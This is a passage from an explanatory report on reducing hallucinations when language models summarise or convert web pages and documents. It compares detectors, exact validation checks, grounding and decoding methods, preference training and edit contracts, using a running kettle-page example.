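Large general-purpose models remain the strongest detectors, but their accuracy varies widely. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models on a new benchmark, HaluCheck. On its main English set, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 84.9% of cases correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 81.5%, GPT-5.4 71.3% and GPT-5 Mini 65.3%. On the part about AI agents, all four scored between 70% and 73% in English. The paper concludes that checking faithfulness in long, multi-step tasks still needs considerable progress.

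These scores are weak evidence of how well a model can check summaries. Models that hallucinated less were also better at locating errors, which the paper attributes to factual knowledge. Such knowledge helps a judge decide whether a statement is true, but Qi and colleagues found that it can interfere when the judge should rely on the source alone.

Mistakes in the human labels also limit how well a detector can score. *FaithLens* cites an earlier finding that 9.1% of the examples in two common test collections were ambiguous and another 6.6% had the wrong label. Some benchmarks also turn graded ratings into a yes or no. *Averaging Bias* describes a benchmark that counts some of its summaries as faithful only if people gave them five out of five for consistency. A detector that accepts a summary rated four is marked wrong, even if the fault was trivial.

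### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a detector catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, slightly higher than FaithJudge's on *FaithBench*.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound summaries | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

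The detector raises 135 alarms, of which only 40 (30%) are right. It makes so many false alarms because there are 19 times as many sound summaries as faulty ones. With the same detector, the share of correct alarms changes as follows:

| Faulty summaries per 1,000 | Alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 89% |

A detector that looks reliable on a benchmark where half the summaries are faulty can be frustrating in ordinary use, where fewer summaries are faulty and a larger share of its warnings are false alarms. That share grows as the summarising model improves.

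The detector is still useful, because a person who reads only the 135 flagged summaries finds 40 of the 50 faulty ones. Only 1.2% of the other 865 are faulty. A stricter rule for acceptance can reduce the risk further. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the saved web pages and had it sort the sentences in VeriGray into their full set of labels. It labelled more than 60% of the sentences explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. People who accepted only those sentences would still have to check the rest.

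A leaderboard that used this detector would report a hallucination rate of 13.5%, although the true rate is 5%. If $r$ is the reported rate, $t$ the share of faulty summaries caught and $f$ the share of sound summaries flagged, the true rate is

$$\frac{r - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The correction works only if $t$ and $f$ come from similar texts and summaries. A detector that makes more errors on one model's style than on another's would need a separate correction for each model.

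### Exact checks for converted data

Bao and colleagues found exact text matching of limited use for summaries because modern models reword so much. Format conversion is different, since most values should survive unchanged, and ordinary software can check them without a model's judgement. A validator already checks the form of a record against its schema, as described earlier. Three further checks test its content:

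- *Matching a value to its place.* If the record stores the address `/article/p[2]/strong` beside the sale price, a program can read the text at that address, find £39.00 and reject a value of 49.00. This is stricter than searching the whole page, where £49.00 also appears.
- *Counting records.* The kettle page has two list items under "Reviews", so a record with one review is missing something.
- *Comparing totals.* The four amounts in the ledger from an earlier section add up to £158.00. If a model changes £17.50 to £71.50, the total becomes £212.00, even though the number of entries is still right.

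Each check is exact but detects only errors in what it measures. The address check passes if the model gives the old price along with that price's address. A count misses the error if the model drops one review and repeats another, and a total stays the same if the model swaps two amounts. Running all three checks and also comparing entry numbers misses far fewer errors. If a conversion has an exact inverse, another option is to convert the output back and compare it with the original.

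False alarms are common when the conversion is supposed to change how a value is written. A schema may require the date 03/04/2026 in the form 2026-04-03, which appears nowhere in the source. A program can convert the source's date by the same rule and compare the results, but the correct rule depends on whether the page is British or American. If the program and the model both use the wrong date order, their results will match and the check will miss the error. Removing commas from numbers can also cause errors. It gives the right wattage for "2,200", but it turns the kettle's capacity from "1,7", the German way of writing 1.7, into 17 litres.

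Derived values have no matching text in the source. If the schema has a field for the discount, the correct value is £10, and a program can confirm it only by subtracting one price from the other. The check also needs a rounding tolerance, since the same discount is 20.4% of the old price and many people would write 20%. No formula exists for a field such as "what reviewers thought", so the developer again has to use entailment models and judges.

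### Errors that no comparison with the source can find

Comparing an output with its source shows only whether the two agree. If the shop meant to charge £93 but typed £39, a faithful record contains 39.00 and passes every check. The same is true if the page is out of date, or if someone supplied the page for last year's kettle. A detector that flags the price is using outside knowledge, which also leads judges to approve additions that are true but not in the source.

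If a detector works from the same text as the model, it cannot detect a digit that text-recognition software misread in a scanned catalogue. Comparing the model's output with the scan would reveal that mistake. Detecting a wrong price printed in the catalogue itself would take a second source, such as the shop's own price list, or someone who knows what the product should cost.

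## Which ways of tying the output to the source reduce these errors?

Besides detecting errors after the model makes them, developers can make errors less likely by letting the model write less of the output or by tying what it writes to identifiable parts of the source, which researchers call grounding. In the strictest methods, which best suit format conversion, the model only chooses material and ordinary software copies it. A summary needs new sentences, so it requires looser methods that steer, check or restrict the model's writing.

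### Labelling a page instead of rewriting it

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, describe an HTML parser that they built to turn huge numbers of web pages into training text for language models. The parser, MinerU-HTML, uses a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which never writes any of the page's text. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits the page into numbered blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and lists.
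2. It makes a shortened copy for the model, for example by keeping only the first 200 characters of a long paragraph.
3. The model labels each block "main" or "other", and constrained decoding blocks every other answer.
4. Software takes the full version of each "main" block from the original page and converts it to Markdown by fixed rules.

The model can't change £39.00 to £93.00 or add a warranty to the kettle page, because it only chooses between two labels. But if it wrongly labels the list of reviews "other", both reviews disappear, and if it labels a toaster advertisement "main", the toaster's price appears in the kettle's text. The conversion rules can also fail, for instance by losing the line through the old price.

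Ma and colleagues compared the parser with two widely used extractors that rely on hand-written rules. The first column of scores measures how much of the text matches the human-checked content of 7,887 pages. The other columns measure how well each extractor preserved special elements on 545 of those pages. A perfect score is 1.

| Extractor | All text | Code blocks | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
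| MinerU-HTML | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Trafilatura | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Like MinerU-HTML, the two older extractors don't generate text, so these scores measure selection and formatting, not hallucination. MinerU-HTML's lead also depends on the benchmark, which the same team built. On a collection of nine older datasets, it scored 0.80 and Trafilatura 0.78.

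In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach against much larger models. Their small model scored 0.878, compared with 0.902 for GPT-5 and 0.910 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had labelled the small model's training examples. The small model was about three points less accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2, but it processed about three pages per second on one graphics processor, which makes it much cheaper to run.

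The main drawback is incomplete coverage. When MinerU-HTML extracted far less text than Trafilatura from the same page, it had usually missed part of the main content. The team's guidelines for "main content" also exclude automatically generated details such as timestamps, which is reasonable for training data but would be a serious omission in a news archive.

### Having the model write a program

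Many websites build thousands of pages from one template, so Ma and colleagues run the model on one page from each group of similar pages, then turn the model's labels into rules for the rest. They estimate that only 0.4% of the 300 billion pages in a public web archive would need the model.

*Web Price Extraction* (2026), a review of ways to collect prices, describes other systems that call a model once to write the extraction rules directly, as a program that then runs on thousands of pages. The program copies values from the page, so it can't invent a warranty unless the model has written a default value into the code. A developer can check the code for such defaults once, whereas a model that reads every page could invent a value on any of them.

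In *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026), GPT-5.4 read three to five pages from each of 16 news publishers and filled in the settings of a fixed extraction program. On 71 other pages, the program's article text scored an F1 of 0.976, compared with 0.980 for the hand-written rules in Fundus and 0.954 for Trafilatura. On tables from five other websites, the program scored 0.929 and Trafilatura 0.461. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference answers for the tables, so some of that lead may come from using the same model for both the settings and the answers.

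Even when most fields are right, many records can still contain an error. In *Co-Scraper*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write a program from three sample pages. The programs scored an F1 of about 95% on the samples. When the team reused them on other pages of the same websites, about 90% of individual fields were exactly right, but only 67% to 71% of pages had every field right. The university pages had four fields each, so independent errors would have left about 64% of them fully correct ($0.895^4$), close to the actual 67%. The errors were therefore spread across many pages, whereas in the JSON tests described earlier they were concentrated in fewer outputs.

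Programs written by models have more trouble with current websites and with lists. *LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods' F1 scores were on average more than 15% lower on current versions of websites than on old saved copies. In the main test on live websites, the best combination of method and model reached an F1 of 48.6, while people scored 86.6. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an established method called AutoScraper scored 37 at finding single values and about 10 at finding lists. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write much better programs.

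A program can also stop working when a website changes its layout. It may then return nothing, which is easy to notice, or silently return whatever is now in the old position. The method therefore becomes somewhat less reliable over time, and it saves money only when there are many similar pages. Wang and colleagues' system took 13 to 18 seconds to build a program, compared with 107 to 238 seconds for AutoScraper.

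Some shops also embed product data in their pages for other software to read, and a program can copy that data without using a model. However, *Cross-Domain Web Information Extraction at Pinterest* (2025) reports that many pages lack this data or have embedded values that contradict what visitors see. A program that copied the embedded price exactly could still give a different price from the one on display.

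### Requiring a quotation or position

If the model has to write the values itself, a developer can require evidence for each one. The model returns a short quotation with every value, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the source. For two wrong fields on the kettle page, the output might be:

```json
{
  "sale_price": {"value": 49.00, "quote": "£49.00"},
  "warranty_months": {"value": 12, "quote": "12-month warranty"}
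}
```

The program rejects the warranty, which isn't on the page, but accepts the old price, because "£49.00" is. A real quotation may still not support the claim if it leaves out words that change its meaning. For example, "Works well" is an exact quotation from Tom's review, but it omits his complaint about the lid. The model may also attach a real quotation to the wrong speaker, or draw a conclusion from it that doesn't follow.

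Asking for the position of the evidence solves part of this problem. If the model returns `/article/p[2]/s` with the price, the program can detect from the `s` tag that the text is crossed out. A position also identifies a single place in the document, even when the same phrase occurs more than once. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" in a document. The model asked the editing software to replace the first occurrence of that phrase, which was in a hidden comment, so the heading stayed the same.

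The broadcasters' study of news assistants found problems with both quotations and sourcing. A program with access to the cited articles could have caught the altered and invented quotations, but not the minister's words that ChatGPT attributed to President Zelensky. Because the assistants chose their own web pages, the study doesn't measure how accurately a model cites a document supplied by the user.

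Quotations make the output longer and slower to produce, and a summary with one after every sentence is tiring to read. Requiring quotations to match the source exactly also causes false alarms when the model straightens a curly apostrophe or rejoins a word that a PDF splits across two lines. A program can usually ignore such differences safely, except in numbers. A rule that each claim must be supported by a single quotation would also exclude some correct statements, such as "The two ratings average 4 out of 5", which needs two quotations and a calculation.

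### Raising the probability of words from the source

Some methods leave the writing to the model but change the probabilities from which it picks each token. An influential example is context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024. It runs the model twice for every token, once with the source and once without, and combines the two scores:

$$\tilde z(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}(w)$$

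Here $z_{\text{with}}(w)$ and $z_{\text{without}}(w)$ are the scores of token $w$ with and without the source, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction raises the scores of tokens that the source makes more likely, relative to those that the model would favour even without the source.

In the earlier example of an unusual 13-month warranty, suppose that with the source, 13 scores 3 and 12 scores 2, so the model has a 27% chance of writing 12. Without the source, 13 scores 0 and 12 still scores 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new scores are 4.5 for 13 and 2 for 12, and the chance of writing 12 falls to about 8%.

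Context-Fidelity Boosting, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead adds a bonus to every token that occurs in the source:

$$\tilde z(w) = z(w) + \Delta(w)$$

The simplest version gives the same bonus to every token that appears on the page. With a bonus of 2, the score of 13 rises from 3 to 5, and the chance of writing 12 falls from 27% to about 5%. But if the page also mentions "12 cups", both numbers get the bonus and the chance stays at 27%. Nor can a fixed bonus help the model choose between £49 and £39, since both prices are on the page.

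Two other versions adjust the bonus. The context-aware version increases it when the source strongly affects the model's predictions. The token-aware version also increases it for tokens that seem relevant, based on the model's attention and on similarity of meaning. The token-aware version could therefore distinguish between the two prices, but only if the model is attending to the right one.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The summary scores come from FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The last column gives accuracy on questions whose source text is designed to contradict what the model probably learned in training. AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that adjusts its own strength.

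| Method | CNN/DM news summaries | XSum news summaries | Answers from conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 86.5% |
| Boosting, context-aware | 97.2 | 66.9 | 34.9% |
| Boosting, token-aware | 94.3 | 55.3 | 32.4% |

Boosting did well on summaries but worst when the source contradicted what the model had learned in training, which is when a user most needs the model to follow the source. The main results compare the methods with each other but not with ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any method improves on it.

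Human ratings were more favourable to token-aware boosting. Three experts rated 100 news summaries and 100 answers from conflicting sources for each method. For faithfulness, they gave token-aware boosting 4.31 out of 5, AdaCAD 4.03 and context-aware decoding 3.82. These scores are hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, and the published ratings combine the two tasks, so the summaries can't be compared separately.

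The fixed bonus took 1.4 seconds per CNN/DM summary, the context-aware version 2.0 seconds and the token-aware version 10.4 seconds. Setting the bonus too high made summaries worse. All these methods need the model's raw scores, so they are hard to use with models that companies offer only as an online service.

### Training on faithful and unfaithful summaries

Training can make faithful wording more likely without extra computation when the model generates text. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models on pairs of summaries, one faithful and one with deliberate errors. To make the faulty versions, they had a language model replace names and other details with false ones, then reword some sentences and add unsupported information.

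They used a method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the source with the request, $y_w$ the faithful summary and $y_l$ the faulty one. The model in training gives a summary the probability $\pi$, and the original model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity falls when the model makes the faithful summary more likely relative to the faulty one.

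The table shows the share of statements in each model's summaries that GPT-4o judged faithful. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the good summaries.

| Qwen2.5 model size | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Pairs helped the two smallest models but gave the larger ones no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing a bigger model had a greater effect. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was more faithful than the trained model a third of its size. Even at a score of 0.96, about a third of ten-statement summaries would contain an error if errors were independent.

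The faulty examples also had to be fairly subtle. When they combined changed details with a little unsupported material, the smallest model scored 0.77, but with a lot of unsupported material it scored 0.71, slightly worse than without any extra training. Lakara and colleagues suggest that heavily altered summaries teach the model to recognise a difference in style instead of faithfulness. Showing the model three faulty versions of each summary instead of one didn't help.

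This method requires preparing examples and training the model on them before anyone uses it. The trained model then takes no longer than before to write summaries of the kind it learned from, but an organisation that switches to a new model has to repeat the training.

### Checking a draft and revising it

A model can also write freely and then correct its draft. *AgenticSum*, the system for clinical notes mentioned earlier, first selects the sentences of a note that seem most important and writes a draft from them. It then measures how much attention the model gave to the source while writing each sentence of the draft, and uses a language model to judge whether the full note supports that sentence. The system rewrites the sentences that fail either check, and repeats the process until it finds no new problems, the attention scores stop changing or it reaches a fixed limit.

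In a survey, 23 people compared drafts with revised summaries in three cases, rating the severity of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5.

| Case | Draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 3.74 | 1.91 |
| Heart and lungs | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Cancer | 4.13 | 1.96 |

The improvement is large, but the drafts in all three cases already contained hallucinations. The survey therefore tests whether the system can repair a bad summary, not how often it improves an ordinary one or damages a good one. When a language model rated summaries of a large set of hospital notes on a similar scale, AgenticSum scored 1.88 and the ordinary model Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.11, a much smaller difference.

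The published formula for selecting sentences adds up all the attention within a sentence and divides by the number of tokens and attention heads. Since each token's attention weights add up to 1, this gives every sentence the same score, so the working software presumably calculates it differently. If selection drops an important sentence, the revision step can't restore it, because it sees only the shortened note. The paper acknowledges that the system doesn't deal with subtle omissions. Each round of checking and rewriting also takes extra computation, which matters in a hospital that wants summaries quickly.

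### Limiting what an edit can change

Editing an existing document allows much stricter control, because most of the text should stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues turn each request into a contract that software enforces. The contract specifies which version of the document the edit applies to, which files the model may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages must stay word for word.

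In one example, a user wants to retitle a paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The contract allows changes to at most two lines of one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. One language model writes the contract, another may review it, and the model that makes the edit can't loosen it afterwards. Software checks the proposed edit and saves it only if the document still matches the version named in the contract.

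The researchers tested the contracts by introducing faults during the edits, such as deleting a protected section. The table compares the methods on the same 30 tasks, which three models each attempted twice. One attempt to rewrite the whole file produced no result because of a technical failure.

| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
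| Replacing exact text, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merge, no contract | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract without review | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract with review | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the standard tool for combining changes to software, handled all 36 attempts in which the only difficulty was that someone else had edited the document in the meantime. But it checks whether two sets of changes fit together, not whether the user asked for them, so it merged most of the faults without flagging them.

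This protection reduced the number of tasks completed. Between 11% and 16% remained unfinished, and a contract that was too strict could block a legitimate edit. In a smaller test, edits with reviewed contracts cost about 8 cents each, including about 1 cent for writing and reviewing the contract.

The researchers planted the faults themselves, and the contracts protected against just those kinds of damage, so the zeros don't show how much ordinary damage a contract would prevent. A contract also doesn't check facts. If a user asks for a new amount in one row of the earlier ledger, a contract can protect the other three rows, but it won't stop the model from writing £71.50 instead of £17.50 in the row it may change. Contracts are also less useful when a task reorganises the document, such as splitting the ledger by category, because every row moves.

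### What instructions achieve alone

The simplest method is to tell the model to use only the passage. Every model on Vectara's leaderboard receives such an instruction, so the leaderboard's hallucination rates measure the errors that remain despite it, but not how many it prevented.

Changing the instruction had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Usman's instruction not to infer reactions and the genetic engineering test's instruction not to fabricate prevented most inventions, but Usman's often failed when the output had required fields. Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common.

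The two instructions that worked named a particular thing to avoid, while the one that backfired asked for accuracy in general. Three experiments on different tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a specific instruction takes little effort to try. It can make the model leave out details that the source supports, so a developer should also test it on complete documents.

### Converting the kettle page with selection, code and checks

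An ordinary converter can turn the product page into Markdown without a model by replacing each tag with the matching punctuation, as long as it keeps the strikethrough on the old price. Converting the page to JSON requires deciding which text belongs in which field, and a model can do that without writing any of the values.

Software first lists every piece of text on the page with its address. The model receives the list and the names of the fields, and returns only addresses, or `null` as an escape value where the page has no answer:

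```json
{
  "name": "/article/h1",
  "capacity_litres": "/article/p[1]",
  "power_watts": "/article/p[1]",
  "old_price": "/article/p[2]/s",
  "sale_price": "/article/p[2]/strong",
  "reviews": ["/article/ul/li[1]", "/article/ul/li[2]"],
  "warranty_months": null
}
```

Code then reads the text at each address and converts it. It takes the number before "litres" as the capacity and the number before "watts" as the power, removes the comma from "2,200", and takes the currency from the pound sign. It splits each review at the first comma and the first colon to get the name, rating and text. If any text doesn't fit the expected pattern, the code stops and reports the problem.

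Before saving the record, the software runs several exact checks:

- Every address exists on the page.
- The sale price isn't inside an `<s>` tag and is lower than the old price.
- The record has as many reviews as the page has list items under "Reviews".
- If the warranty is `null`, the words "warranty" and "guarantee" don't appear on the page.

The second check rejects the output if the model chooses the crossed-out price as the sale price, and the third rejects it if the model leaves out Tom's review. The last check can raise a false alarm, for example if a reviewer complains that there is no warranty, so a person should look at the pages it flags.

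This pipeline is less flexible because a developer has to write a pattern for each field, and a shop that writes "1.7 l" instead of "1.7 litres" will cause an error until someone updates the code. If thousands of pages share the same layout, the developer can save the addresses and stop calling the model, as the program-writing systems do, while keeping the checks in case the layout changes.

A model still has to write the summary, but it can work from the finished record, which has separate fields for the old and new prices. Code can confirm that every number in the summary appears in the record, but a detector or a person still has to judge whether "finds the lid stiff" is a fair account of a review that begins with "Works well".
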